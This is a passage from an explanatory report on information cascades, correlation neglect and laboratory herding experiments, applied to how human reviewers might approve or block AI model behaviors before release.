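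Small restrictions on the answers can undo this. Their survey mentions a scale that stops at 75%, so everyone more confident than that gives the same answer. With 70% accurate signals and even starting odds, every later reviewer answers 75% once reassuring signals lead by three, because even a worrying signal then leaves them 84% confident. If the behavior is intolerable, this happens about 8% of the time. A form that asks for "low", "medium" or "high" confidence has the same weakness at every level, since each answer covers a range of beliefs.

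The survey notes that adding a verdict can even make matters worse if it is an attractive compromise. Suppose a correct approval or block is worth 1, a mistaken one is worth 0, and "approve with restrictions" is worth 0.75 in either state. The first reviewer, who is 70% confident one way or the other, chooses restrictions whatever the batch contains. So does everyone else, and no one learns anything from earlier verdicts. Without the compromise, reviewers far down a long line would be right about 84% of the time, for an average payoff of about 0.84. The extra option therefore gains the first reviewer 0.05 and loses each of those later reviewers about twice that.

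Learning fails in Banerjee's main model even though people can choose any number between 0 and 1. Only the one correct number earns a reward. Some people have no signal, and others receive a number that is either exactly right or pure noise, without knowing which. If two people have already chosen 0.62 and a third has a signal of 0.40, the third gains nothing by choosing a number in between. A third person who joins the other two would have done the same with a signal of 0.41. An infinite range of choices therefore reveals little about people's signals when only an exact hit is rewarded.

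Splitting a question into many parts can preserve some information even if each part is prone to cascades. In *Social Learning of Ranking*, Haddadan and Gao (2026) study people who compare two items at a time from a long list. Each comparison soon locks into a cascade, and when individual judgements are 70% accurate, about 15% of comparisons lock in the wrong order. But the errors in different comparisons are independent, so someone who combines all the comparisons can still find a short list that very probably contains the best items. Reviewers of an AI release could similarly judge many specific behaviors separately, though this would help much less if the same blind spot affected all their judgements.

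### When evidence has a price

Testing takes time and money, and in the binary model even a tiny cost stops everyone after the first reviewer from doing it.

The first reviewer starts at even odds, and a 70% accurate test raises the chance of a right verdict from 50% to 70%. Suppose the result is reassuring and the reviewer approves. The second reviewer can copy the approval and be right 70% of the time. If the second reviewer also runs a test, there is a 58% chance of another reassuring result, after which approval is right 84.5% of the time. There is a 42% chance of a worrying result, which leaves the odds even and either verdict right half the time. The average is

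0.58 × 84.5% + 0.42 × 50% = 70%

The second reviewer gains nothing from testing, since the result either confirms the verdict they would have given anyway or produces a tie. If they have to pay anything for the test, they will copy the first reviewer instead. The third reviewer knows this and faces the same choice, as does everyone after them. The line therefore relies on a single test and is wrong 30% of the time, about twice as often as when tests are free.

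An exact tie is a special case. If the second reviewer's test were 75% accurate, it would be worth up to five percentage points. But testing costs also stop learning when signals are unbounded, even though such signals otherwise guarantee it. In the unbounded example, a test after n approvals in a row raises the chance of a right verdict by 1/(2n + 2)², which is 25 percentage points for the first reviewer, about 6 for the second and 1 for the fifth. If a test costs slightly more than 1% of what a right verdict is worth, reviewers stop testing after four approvals, and the chance that those approvals are wrong stays at 10% forever.

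The error that remains is close to the square root of a test's cost relative to the value of a right verdict. To reduce the error to 1%, a test would have to cost about a ten-thousandth of that value. Higher stakes reduce the error because they lower the relative cost of any given test. But a reviewer who considers only the present decision still undervalues the test, since later reviewers would benefit from it too.

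### Learning from what happened afterward

People can often see how earlier decisions turned out, but this does not always correct mistakes, as Cao and Hirshleifer (2002) explain in *Taking the Road Less Traveled*. Suppose a safe project always pays 1 and a risky one pays either 2 or 0, with a 45% chance of paying 2. The first person gets an unfavorable signal about the risky project and picks the safe one. The second gets a favorable signal, which only cancels the first and brings the chance back to 45%, so the second person also picks the safe project. Everyone can see that the safe project pays 1, but nobody ever learns what the risky one would have paid. If signals are 70% accurate and the risky project would pay 2, there is a 30% chance that nobody ever tries it.

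Blocking a model is like choosing the safe project, because reviewers cannot learn from outcomes that the block was a mistake. If the company never releases the model, nobody sees how it would have behaved in public use. Approving a model does produce evidence, but how useful that evidence is depends on how visible the harm is.

Suppose two approvals have put the chance that a behavior is tolerable at about 84%. If it is intolerable, it causes a serious incident in one month out of fifty. A year without incidents raises the 84% only to about 87%, because even an intolerable behavior has a 78% chance of causing none in a year. If people trace only one in ten such incidents back to the behavior, a year with no traced incidents is almost no evidence that it is tolerable, and they would need more than forty years on average to discover the mistake. If the behavior instead spoiled every second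 answer, people would notice at once.

When results vary by chance, a run of bad ones can break a cascade. But *Taking the road less traveled by* (Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, 2011), the published version of the same work, confirms that groups still often converge on poor decisions, and that more communication can make the average decision less accurate. In an example from the 2002 version, two projects are almost equally good on average, and the first person chooses the steadier one after an unfavorable signal about the other. If the second person sees that the steadier project paid very slightly more than expected, this outweighs a favorable signal about the other project, and the group settles after one signal. If the news had arrived a turn later, the second person would have acted on their own signal and revealed it.

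People can also struggle to learn from others when they see outcomes but not the decisions behind them. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, use the example of parents who can see how many children fall ill but not how many are vaccinated. In one version, a vaccinated child has a 10% chance of falling ill if the disease is mild and a 20% chance if it is highly infectious. For an unvaccinated child, the chances are 80% and 90%. Suppose 50% of parents would vaccinate against the infectious disease and 36% against the mild one, because their private information is usually right. About 55% of children fall ill in both cases, so parents can't tell from the illness rate which disease it is.

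This kind of failure becomes more likely as private information improves. If parents have little information of their own, they all act on the same public belief, and everyone can work out roughly how many vaccinate. But good private information makes their choices hard to predict. In the example, learning can fail once private signals alone can move a parent's belief from 50% to below 36% or above 64%. In Wolitzky's own 2018 model, where a large population samples past outcomes at random, learning instead succeeds when private signals are informative. The effect of better private information therefore depends on how people observe outcomes.

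The equivalent in AI would be companies privately adding safeguards when they suspect a behavior is dangerous. A low number of public incidents could then mean either that the behavior is harmless or that it is dangerous and most companies are guarding against it.

Smith and Sørensen had described a related problem in 2000, among people who see one another's choices but want different things. The social belief can settle at a point where the mix of choices is the same whichever state is true. People then go on choosing differently forever, and nobody can learn from their choices which state is true.

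### Passing on the reasons

Reviewers who explain their verdicts pass on some of their evidence, but partial explanations make wrong cascades less likely without preventing them. In the binary model with 70% accurate signals and even starting odds, two approvals no longer start a lasting cascade if each reviewer learns the previous reviewer's private signal as well as all earlier verdicts. If the third and fourth batches are both worrying, the fourth reviewer knows about both, finds the evidence tied, and blocks. But if the fourth reviewer approves, the fifth will approve whatever the fourth and fifth batches contain, and so will everyone after that. The chance of a wrong cascade falls from 15.5% to about 9%.

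Cao and Hirshleifer prove in a more general setting that wrong cascades can still last forever when each person hears the previous person's signal. They also consider people who can pay to learn everything the previous person knows, including what that person heard from others. If everyone paid, the evidence would keep accumulating and the group would reach the right answer. But at any price, however small, someone eventually declines to pay, because once the shared evidence is strong, copying the last verdict is almost as good as hearing the reasons for it. That person can then pass on only their own signal and the list of verdicts.

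## Why confidence can grow after the evidence has stopped

A wrong consensus is harder to overturn when its members mistake copied verdicts for separate findings. Each new copy makes them more confident, so modest bad news hardly moves them. The same news can end a cascade whose members reason correctly, because they know that it rests on very little evidence.

### How one finding can reopen a cascade

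In the simple binary model with 70% accurate signals, the odds that a behavior is tolerable stay at 49:9, or about 5.4:1, throughout an approval cascade. If an outside group then publishes an adverse test result exactly as reliable as one reviewer's private signal, the odds fall to 7:3. If the next reviewer's batch is worrying, the odds fall to 1:1 and the reviewer follows the batch and blocks the behavior, so private evidence affects decisions again.

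Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade *fragile* if a single public signal, no more accurate than a private one, has some chance of breaking it. Every cascade in the binary model is fragile, no matter how long it has lasted.

A broken cascade can also resume. If the next batch is reassuring, the reviewer approves and the odds return to 49:9. After one adverse finding, the line ends up blocking about 59% of the time if the behavior is intolerable, but only about 5% of the time if it is tolerable.

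A visible dissent can have the same effect as a public finding. Suppose the odds are 49:9 (about 5.4:1) and one reviewer in ten is a specialist with 90% accurate signals, but nobody knows who the specialists are. Ordinary reviewers approve whatever they find, so a block can come only from a specialist with a worrying batch, and it divides the odds by nine. An approval most likely comes from an ordinary reviewer, so it raises the odds only to 5.9:1.

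According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, Callander and Hörner found that people who see how many chose each option, but not in what order, are sometimes right to side with the minority. This is because a lone dissenter probably chose late and had strong evidence.

### Counting copies as evidence

*Correlation neglect* means treating pieces of information as independent when they share a source. The following calculation, made for this report, shows how much it can matter in a cascade.

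Suppose ten reviewers have approved. The first two verdicts revealed reassuring signals, and the other eight were copies. A reviewer who treats all ten as separate findings multiplies the odds by 7:3 ten times and gets about 4,800:1. The correct odds are still 5.4:1, so this reviewer estimates the chance of error at 0.02% when it is actually 15.5%.

| Approvals in a row | Odds if the reader allows for copying | Odds if the reader counts every approval | Adverse findings needed, allowing for copying | Adverse findings needed, counting every approval |
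|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4:1 | 5.4:1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.4:1 | 13:1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5.4:1 | 69:1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.4:1 | 4,800:1 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 5.4:1 | 23 million:1 | 1 | 19 |

The last two columns show how many public adverse findings, each 70% accurate, must come out before a worrying private batch can change the next verdict. After ten approvals, a reviewer who counts every approval as separate evidence needs nine such findings. By then, someone who allowed for the copying would put the odds that the behavior is intolerable at about 377:1.

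The calculation assumes that all nine findings appear before anyone else approves. If a new approval follows each finding, the approval cancels the finding in this reviewer's count, and the consensus never weakens.

Until bad news arrives, the two kinds of reviewer give the same verdicts. *Learning to Unlearn* confirms that both start a cascade after the first two approvals. Both then approve every time, so nobody could tell from the sheet whether the next reviewer's confidence was 84% or 99.98%.

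### How naive readers become certain of a falsehood

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study the purest form of this mistake, in which people understand that those before them acted on private information but overlook that they were also learning from others. The paper attributes this to limited attention rather than to a belief that everyone earlier was too foolish to learn from others.

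Correct reasoning strictly limits how often people become confident in something false. Eyster and Rabin show that, with even starting odds, the chance of becoming at least 99% sure of a false claim is at most 1 in 99. Such confidence is justified only if it arises at least 99 times as often when the claim is true as when it is false, so even if it always arose when the claim was true, it could arise at most one time in 99 when the claim was false. By the same reasoning, at most one line in 4,800 could reach odds of 4,800:1 in favor of an intolerable behavior, but with correlation neglect, 15.5% of lines do.

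The mistake also causes trouble where correct reasoning would guarantee learning. In Eyster and Rabin's main model, people report exact probabilities and their signals can be arbitrarily strong. Either feature alone would lead rational people to the truth. But a naive third person counts the first signal twice, once from the first report and again from the second, which already included it. The fourth person counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. From the second person on, each person gives the first signal as much weight as all the other signals combined.

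The next table applies this rule to six reviewers whose signals all happen to be as strong as one that is 70% accurate. The first two signals are reassuring and the other four are worrying.

| Reviewer | Private signal | Correct report of "tolerable" | Naive report of "tolerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reassuring | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | Reassuring | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | Worrying | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | Worrying | 50% | 97% |
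| 5 | Worrying | 30% | 99.9% |
| 6 | Worrying | 16% | 99.9999% |

The naive reviewers grow more confident even though all the new evidence contradicts their view. Further worrying signals of the same strength would never change their minds.

Much stronger signals could correct a false belief, but Eyster and Rabin prove that they don't always come in time. However strong signals can be, naive people have some chance of becoming certain of a falsehood. In simulations with the unbounded signals used earlier, this happened about 11% of the time. By the tenth person, 11% of naive reports gave the truth a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of rational ones. In *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, Sánchez Peña (2026) repaired a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty, without changing the result.

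Moderate confidence can therefore be a bad sign. If naive people's reports stay between 90% and 99% for a long time, the claim is probably false. Their double counting should quickly have pushed them to near certainty, and only a steady supply of contrary private evidence could have prevented that.

Naive people can do worse than if they had never seen anyone else's choices, which cannot happen on average to rational people. Suppose the penalty for a reported probability is the fourth power of its distance from the truth. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 1/16. In the simulated example, naive people have an average penalty of about 1/9, because they are completely wrong about one time in nine.

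A standing committee can also go wrong, even though its members keep gathering evidence of their own. Eyster and Rabin consider three people who take turns forever and get a new signal each time. Any of them would eventually learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but if they listen to one another naively, all three may become certain of the same falsehood.

This is an extreme model. People who also pay too little attention to others' choices would stop short of certainty, but if they could become 90% sure of the truth, they could also become 90% sure of a falsehood. The mistake disappears if each person sees only the report just before theirs, because that report already contains all the earlier evidence, so nobody counts anything twice.

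Naive people in this model don't double-count evidence that everyone can see. If ten reviewers all approve because of the same published test, an eleventh who has read it knows what they relied on. Eyster and Rabin contrast this naivety with the "persuasion bias" studied by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, in which repetition itself convinces people, though a review board may make both errors.

### Misjudging how many people copied

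Most reviewers probably realize that some of their predecessors copied, but don't know how many. *Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) models this case. Some people see all the earlier verdicts, others have only their own signal, and nobody can tell which is which. Those with only their own signal keep supplying independent evidence, so people who know how large that group is eventually learn the truth, even if signals are bounded.

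Suppose 80% of reviewers see the sheet and are in an approval cascade, but the behavior is intolerable. All of them approve, and so do the 30% of independent reviewers who get misleading signals, which makes 86% approvals overall. Someone who knows the 80% figure would expect 94% approvals if the behavior were tolerable and 86% if it were not, so they would correctly conclude that it is intolerable. Someone who thinks only half the reviewers see the sheet would expect 85% and 65%, so they would take the same record as strong evidence that the behavior is tolerable and become more certain of this as the record grows.

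Bohren proves that what people learn depends on how accurately they estimate copying. People who greatly underestimate it may become certain of either the truth or a falsehood. People who are roughly right about it learn the truth. People who greatly overestimate it never settle on a belief, because they dismiss most approvals as copies and treat every block as new information. For signals that are 70% accurate, Bohren's conditions give the following limits.

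| Actual share who see earlier verdicts | Beliefs about the share that allow false certainty | Beliefs that lead to the truth | Beliefs that prevent settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | Below 50% | Above 50% |
| 50% | Below 28% | 28% to 69% | Above 69% |
| 80% | Below 71% | 71% to 87% | Above 87% |
| 95% | Below 93% | 93% to 97% | Above 97% |

Someone who ignores copying altogether still learns the truth if few people copy, but if nearly everyone does, slightly misjudging the share who copy is enough to cause permanent error. This is worrying, because it is hard to see how a reviewer could estimate that share to within two or three percentage points.

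The timing of public information matters too. Bohren's example is parents who see others refusing vaccines and have to decide whether vaccines cause autism. If the parents reason correctly, a health campaign can start at any time without affecting what they eventually conclude. If they underestimate how much other parents copy one another, each further refusal strengthens the false belief, so a late campaign has to be stronger or more frequent than an early one. If they overestimate copying, the campaign has to continue indefinitely, because parents keep abandoning even a correct consensus.

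Early information does not always help, however. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if a public finding slightly more accurate than a private signal appears before anyone has chosen, it starts a cascade at once and does the same harm as a slightly better-informed first reviewer.

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, extend the analysis to groups whose members make different mistakes. They assume everyone is already certain of something and work out what verdicts those people would give. If the verdicts fit each person's belief better than the alternative, as 86% approvals did for the person who expected 85% or 65%, the group can get stuck in those beliefs. Lasting disagreement also requires some way for people's beliefs to move apart in the first place.

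Such disagreements can arise even though everyone sees the same record. Unbiased people can also go wrong because they don't realize that others are biased, and Bohren and Hauser find that this can do as much harm as the bias itself. But people with approximately correct models still learn the truth, as long as some verdicts remain informative whatever people believe. A group whose members double-count to very different degrees may also learn the truth when a group of identical, average members would not.

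### Teaching people to read the record

*Learning to Unlearn* examines whether training could solve the problem. Before choosing, each person can pay to learn how to interpret earlier choices correctly. The paper shows that somebody will eventually go against the consensus if training is valuable enough at every point and there is always some minimum chance that a trained person will dissent. If at least 20% of people find the training worth its price and a trained person always dissents, the average wait for the first dissent is at most five people. A subsidy that raised the 20% to 40% would halve that maximum.

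The paper defines an incorrect cascade as one where the naive and correct readings of the record favor opposite choices. This definition leaves out the ordinary wrong cascade, in which both readings favor the same wrong choice. For example, after ten approvals of an intolerable behavior, a trained reviewer would lower the odds that it is tolerable from 4,800:1 to 5.4:1 and still approve it.

Training becomes useful once reviewers have adverse findings to interpret. Suppose four such findings become public after the ten approvals. An untrained reviewer still puts the odds at 161 to 1 in favor of "tolerable" and approves, while a trained one sees an 84% chance that the behavior is intolerable and blocks. Training raises the chance of a correct verdict from 16% to 84%.

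The model also assumes that people weigh the cost of training against its true benefit, but someone who is more than 99% sure of the answer would see little reason to train. And a single dissent ends the cascade only in the paper's sense, because untrained reviewers would weigh it as one verdict against all the approvals.

### When overconfidence helps the group

People who trust their own evidence too much make the opposite mistake, which can benefit those who come after them. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues that uses the coin-toss rule for ties, a second person who is even slightly overconfident follows their own signal instead of tossing a coin. They lose nothing, because both options were equally good. Their choice now reveals their signal, so everyone from the third person onward does better on average. With 70% accurate signals, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from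 about 25% to 19%.

Stronger overconfidence makes early reviewers less accurate but can help later ones. If the first ten reviewers rely entirely on their own batches, and everyone knows it, each of the ten is wrong 30% of the time. But the line then settles on the wrong verdict only about 6% of the time, compared with 15.5% if everyone reasons correctly.

Reviewers can also be permanently overconfident. If they all believe their own signals are 85% accurate, when everyone's are really 70% accurate, a cascade starts only once one verdict leads by three. The chance of a wrong cascade then falls to about 7%. If they believe their own signals are 99% accurate, the lead must reach six and the chance falls below 1%. But before that cascade starts, an average of about fifteen reviewers act on their own evidence and are wrong 30% of the time. If their overconfidence were unlimited, reviewers would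 never learn from each other.

*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) finds a similar pattern with condescension, which means underrating the quality of others' information. Mild condescension improves the group's results, but too much leads to bad outcomes, as does overrating others' information.

### What the reaction to bad news reveals

How a group responds to a modest warning can help show what kind of consensus it has. Suppose ten reviewers have approved a behavior, and then several adverse findings, each 70% accurate, are released together. If the reviewers know that the consensus is a cascade, there is a 58% chance that nobody blocks the behavior after one finding, because the next reviewer may have a reassuring batch. The chance falls to 29% after two findings and 12% after three, and after four the next reviewer is certain to block it. If the reviewers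 count all ten approvals as separate evidence, nobody blocks it even after eight findings.

A lack of reaction to one piece of bad news is weak evidence about the kind of consensus, but a lack of reaction to four would rule out a simple rational cascade. This test works only if the news is modest, because a finding ten thousand times as likely if the behavior were intolerable as if it were tolerable would overturn both kinds of consensus.

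Some experimental evidence supports hardening. Bohren cites a study in which better-informed participants broke 65% of cascades after two identical choices, but only 15% after five or more.

A consensus that withstands bad news may still be sound. If all ten reviewers had approved independently, odds of 4,800:1 would be correct, and the group would be right to keep its view despite several adverse findings. Reviewers might also stand by their approval because reversing it would embarrass them or delay a product. Telling these cases apart would require finding out which of the ten would have blocked if their own batch had been worrying.

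## What laboratory experiments found

In the laboratory, researchers can see people's private signals as well as their choices, so they can tell when someone follows others against their own evidence. People often do this, but less readily than the simple binary model predicts, and most cascades break when many people choose in sequence.

### The first urn experiment

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the simple binary model into a game. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b". The experimenters picked an urn at random without saying which. Six students each drew a ball in private and put it back, then took turns publicly guessing which urn was in use. They knew all the earlier guesses but not which balls the other students had drawn. A correct guess paid $2. The experiment ran for 12 sessions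 of 15 periods each, with 72 students in total.

Each ball indicated the correct urn two times out of three. After two matching guesses, a student whose own ball indicated the other urn could therefore expect to earn an average of $1.33 by following the earlier guesses, compared with 67 cents by following the ball.

Cascades formed in most periods in which the early guesses made them possible. Goeree and colleagues later re-tallied 45 periods of the basic game. In 64% of them, one urn got two guesses ahead and everyone after that chose it. In another 27%, a cascade began but someone broke it. Students who drew a ball that contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, while those with a confirming ball did so about 5% of the time. If everyone had reasoned as the model assumes, about one cascade in five would have settled on the wrong urn.

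Anderson and Holt also ran three sessions with added draws that everyone could see, and six others with urns that made the evidence harder to weigh. In those six, "b" balls made up one seventh of the first urn and two sevenths of the second. A "b" is therefore twice as likely to come from the second urn, but an "a" favors the first by only 6:5. Because one "b" outweighs three "a" balls, a student who just counts balls will often guess wrong.

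### Whether the students were reasoning or using shortcuts

Anderson and Holt concluded that people generally used their information efficiently and followed others when doing so was rational. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted this because most of the choices were easy ones, where several simple rules give the same answer as Bayes' rule.

In the sessions with unequal urns, Bayes' rule and simple counting gave different answers for 79 choices. Students followed Bayes' rule in 39 of these, no better than tossing a coin, and followed their own ball in 52 of the 79. They improved little with practice. In sessions without public draws, they made 84 correct choices out of 108 in the first two periods and 89 out of 108 in the last two.

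Even a perfect score would not have proved that the students used Bayes' rule. With these urns, they could always have found the right answer by checking whether the share of "b" balls was closer to one seventh or two sevenths.

Huck and Oechssler then put a cascade problem in the final exam of a microeconomics course that had covered Bayesian reasoning. They told 63 students what imaginary predecessors had chosen, how accurate everyone's signals were, and that all the predecessors had chosen rationally. Option A had a 49% chance of being right before anyone received a signal. Each student got one of three versions of the problem.

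| Earlier choices | Student's own signal | Chance that A is right | Correct answer | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, from a 90% accurate signal | A, 90% accurate | 49% | B | 6 of 21 |
| A, A, from 60% accurate signals | B, 65% accurate | 54% | A | 7 of 21 |
| B, B, B, B, from 60% accurate signals | A, 65% accurate | 54% | A | 16 of 21 |

Only 29 of the 63 answers were right, or 46%. (The paper's text gives 53%, which does not match its counts.) The rule "follow your own signal" accounts for 45 answers, or 71%. Students did well on the third version, where that rule happens to be correct, but only three of the 21 could explain why. Nobody gave the correct reasoning for the other two versions.

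In the first version, the student is in the same position as the second diner in Banerjee's restaurant example. Most students chose the option their own signal favored, so the herd in that example would probably not have started.

The exam is strong evidence that people don't work through Bayes' rule. It is weaker evidence about whether they would follow a crowd in practice, because the options were almost equally likely to be right. In the first version, following one's own signal lowered the chance of being right by only two percentage points.

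### Longer lines and broken cascades

A cascade has little time to break in a line of only six people. Goeree and colleagues ran the same kind of game with 20 or 40 people, using signals that were 56% or 67% accurate. Students at two California universities earned $1 for a correct guess and 10 cents for a wrong one.

According to the standard theory, nearly every line should enter one cascade and stay in it. A cascade lasted to the end in only 8 of the 116 forty-person lines and 17 of the 206 twenty-person lines. In the other lines, cascades formed, broke and formed again.

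| Signal accuracy | People in line | Lines with an unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades | Broken wrong cascades followed by a correct one | Broken correct cascades followed by a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20 | 5 of 116 | 3.5 | 23% | 7% |
| 56% | 40 | 0 of 56 | 7.5 | 11% | 6% |
| 67% | 20 | 12 of 90 | 3.0 | 31% | 9% |
| 67% | 40 | 8 of 60 | 3.7 | 20% | 1% |

On average, 84% of the people who broke a cascade held a signal that contradicted it, so later people could learn something about the evidence from a break. The next person usually responded sensibly, returning to the old cascade about 90% of the time if their own signal supported it.

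Goeree and colleagues call these cascades self-correcting because wrong ones reversed more often than correct ones, and later cascades were right more often than earlier ones. But correction was slow, and when a wrong cascade broke, the next one was also wrong in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the version of the game. In two sequences, every person guessed wrong.

### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

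Goeree and colleagues explain these patterns with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. If a person believes that urn A is right with probability π, the chance that they choose A is

1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π)))

The number λ measures how strongly people respond to the difference in payoffs. At zero they choose at random, and as λ grows their choices approach those the standard theory predicts. A λ of about 6.1 fit the pooled data best. At that value, someone who is 56% sure picks the less likely urn about a third of the time, compared with about 12% of the time for someone who is 67% sure and less than 1% for someone who is 90% sure.

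This explains why people whose signal contradicts a cascade break it more often than people whose signal agrees with it. They would lose much less by going against it. Every choice therefore carries a little information, even in a long run of identical ones. If people allow for one another's mistakes in this way, the social belief eventually converges on the truth, although individuals still make some wrong choices.

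The model also explains why cascades last longer when signals are more accurate. Suppose one urn has received two more guesses than the other, and the next person's signal favors the urn that is behind. If everyone so far has followed the standard theory, guessing against the majority costs that person an average of 10 cents when signals are 56% accurate, 30 cents when they are 67% accurate and 45 cents when they are 75% accurate. In one extra session with 75% accurate signals, 28 of 30 twenty-person lines had an unbroken cascade. The other cascades may therefore have been fragile largely because signals were weak.

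Payoff-sensitive mistakes do not fully explain the results. If they did, people in a tie would choose at random, but 85% followed their own signal. The model fits much better if we also assume that people count their own signal as about two and a half signals. Two earlier guesses are then not quite enough to outweigh it, but three are. This delays cascades, as with the overconfident reviewers described earlier, so more guesses reveal people's own signals.

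### How much evidence people need before they follow others

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) combined data from 13 experiments to measure people's reluctance to follow others against their own signal. People who want to be right should contradict their signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average person did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded about 2:1. When following others would have paid better, most people did not.

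In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on that paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object to how Weizsäcker calculated the odds. He grouped people who had the same signal and had seen the same earlier choices, then counted how often the signal turned out to be wrong. Many of these situations came up only a few times, so chance could push the count far from the true probability. In four data sets, the counts even wrongly implied that the first person in line should contradict their own signal.

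People who make more mistakes when less money is at stake can look more stubborn than they are. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who weigh the evidence correctly and make only this kind of mistake. Weizsäcker's method wrongly suggested that these players demanded extra evidence before contradicting their private signals.

They therefore recalculated the odds from the signal accuracies that the experimenters had set, using about 31,000 choices by nearly 3,000 people. Their data overlapped with Weizsäcker's by about 95%.

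| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one's own signal is wrong at which half of people contradict it | 68% | 61% |
| Same threshold as odds | 2.1:1 | 1.6:1 |
| Correct choices when following others pays better | 44% | 60% |

The bias remains, but it is smaller and costs little. People earned 87% of what they could have earned when following others was the better choice, and 93% when following their own signal was. The comment also mentions *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?* (March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer, 2012), which reports a single experiment with almost 20,000 observations in which the bias nearly disappeared.

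Cascades can form easily under either threshold. When signals are 70% accurate, a person whose signal contradicts two matching verdicts still faces odds of 2.3 to 1 that the group is right, enough for the average person to follow it. When signals are 60% accurate, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, so the average person would follow the group only after a third matching verdict.

Some people may follow their own signals out of consideration for others. In an experiment reported in *Altruistic Observational Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2016), people played in two parallel lines, but later players could see the choices of only one line. When the gain from following the crowd was fairly small, people whose choices were visible contradicted their own signals significantly less often than people whose choices were hidden. They seem to have accepted a slightly worse chance of being right to pass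 on information. The theory assumes that nobody does this, so it may overstate the information externality when people give up little by following their own signals.

### Telling a cascade from agreement

To separate cascades from herds, Çelen and Kariv gave people signals from a continuous range and asked each person to commit to a cutoff before seeing their signal. Suppose signals run from −10 to 10, and high ones favor option A. A person who sets a cutoff of −6 will choose A for any signal above −6 and B for any signal below it, so they lean toward A but are not in a cascade. Someone who sets the cutoff at −10 is in a cascade, because they will choose A whatever their signal is.

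In a later experiment of the same kind, Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010) showed people either the previous person's action or that person's advice. People were more willing to follow the advice than to copy the action, although in theory the two are equally informative. One reviewer's recommendation to approve could therefore influence the next reviewer more than a recorded approval would, even if both rest on the same evidence.

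Cascades can also form when one of the two choices is invisible. In *Social learning with partial and aggregate information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck had people decide in turn whether to invest. Participants could see how many earlier people had invested, but not how many had declined or what their own place in the sequence was. In theory, cascades should form only on investing. The experiment produced fewer of these than predicted, but it also produced cascades on not investing. Participants apparently inferred something from a low count even though they could not tell how many people had declined. An AI company that can see which models its rivals have released, but not which they have held back, is in a similar position.

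### When copying hurts and when it helps

Urn experiments suggest that people give their own signals too much weight. They can also misinterpret other people's choices by counting the same evidence several times, as in the theory of correlation neglect.

*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which four people act at the same time, and each new group of four sees what the earlier groups did. An example shows why this is hard. Suppose people report the balance of their evidence, with +1 for a reassuring signal and −1 for a worrying one. The first four all have reassuring signals, so each reports +1. The next four all have worrying signals. Each adds the four earlier reports to their own −1 and reports +3. The eight signals are evenly balanced, but the eight reports add up to +16.

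A person in the third group can recover the truth by adding the second group's reports and subtracting three times the first group's, which gives 12 − 12 = 0. Rational people should therefore move away from the earliest reports. The participants rarely did, and they would have done much better on average if they had used only their own signals.

Dasaratha and He found in *An Experiment on Network Density* (2019) that seeing more predecessors' guesses made people more accurate only when those predecessors had not all drawn on the same earlier guesses. Many people may simply count how many others made each choice. In *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making in a virtual pedestrian route choice* (2025), participants in a simulated evacuation watched eleven others choose a route. They mostly followed the majority and did not give more weight to recent choices.

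Agranov and colleagues found a setting in which copying helps. Groups of eight guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. In each of 20 rounds, each person guessed and then saw a new ball, whose color matched the urn's majority color 60% of the time. The experiment had 606 participants, and what they saw depended on their group.

- Some saw only their own balls.
- Some saw their own balls and everyone's guesses.
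- Some saw everyone's balls.
- Some saw everyone's balls and everyone's guesses.

The guesses added no information for people who could see every ball, yet people who saw both the balls and the guesses were right about 5% more often than those who saw only the balls. The guesses helped most when the numbers of red and green balls were close, raising the share of people who chose the majority color from 73% to 79%. When one color far outnumbered the other, people mostly ignored the guesses.

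The likely explanation is that people make mistakes when they tally evidence, and other people's guesses help them catch these mistakes. A simple model in which each person combines an imperfect tally of the balls with one other person's latest guess could reproduce the results. One weakness is that the people who saw only balls took part online, while half of those who also saw guesses took part in a laboratory. But the online and laboratory halves of that second group behaved almost identically, so the setting probably does not explain the difference.

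When people could not see one another's balls, seeing the guesses still helped. People who saw their own balls and everyone's guesses did better by round 13 than people who saw only their own balls did by round 20, but they learned more slowly than people who saw all the balls. Groups of eight beat groups of four by about 10% when everyone could see both balls and guesses, but had no advantage when people could see only one another's guesses. If release reviewers behave the same way, doubling the size of a board may achieve little unless its members also share their evidence.

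People can also copy too little in networks where some have better information than others. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, found that participants reacted too weakly to new information and did not imitate their better-informed neighbors enough.

### What urns cannot show about expert review

Participants in urn experiments know exactly how accurate their own signals are, and they usually know that everyone else's are equally accurate. A reviewer with a batch of test records has to judge how strong that evidence is, and may misjudge it.

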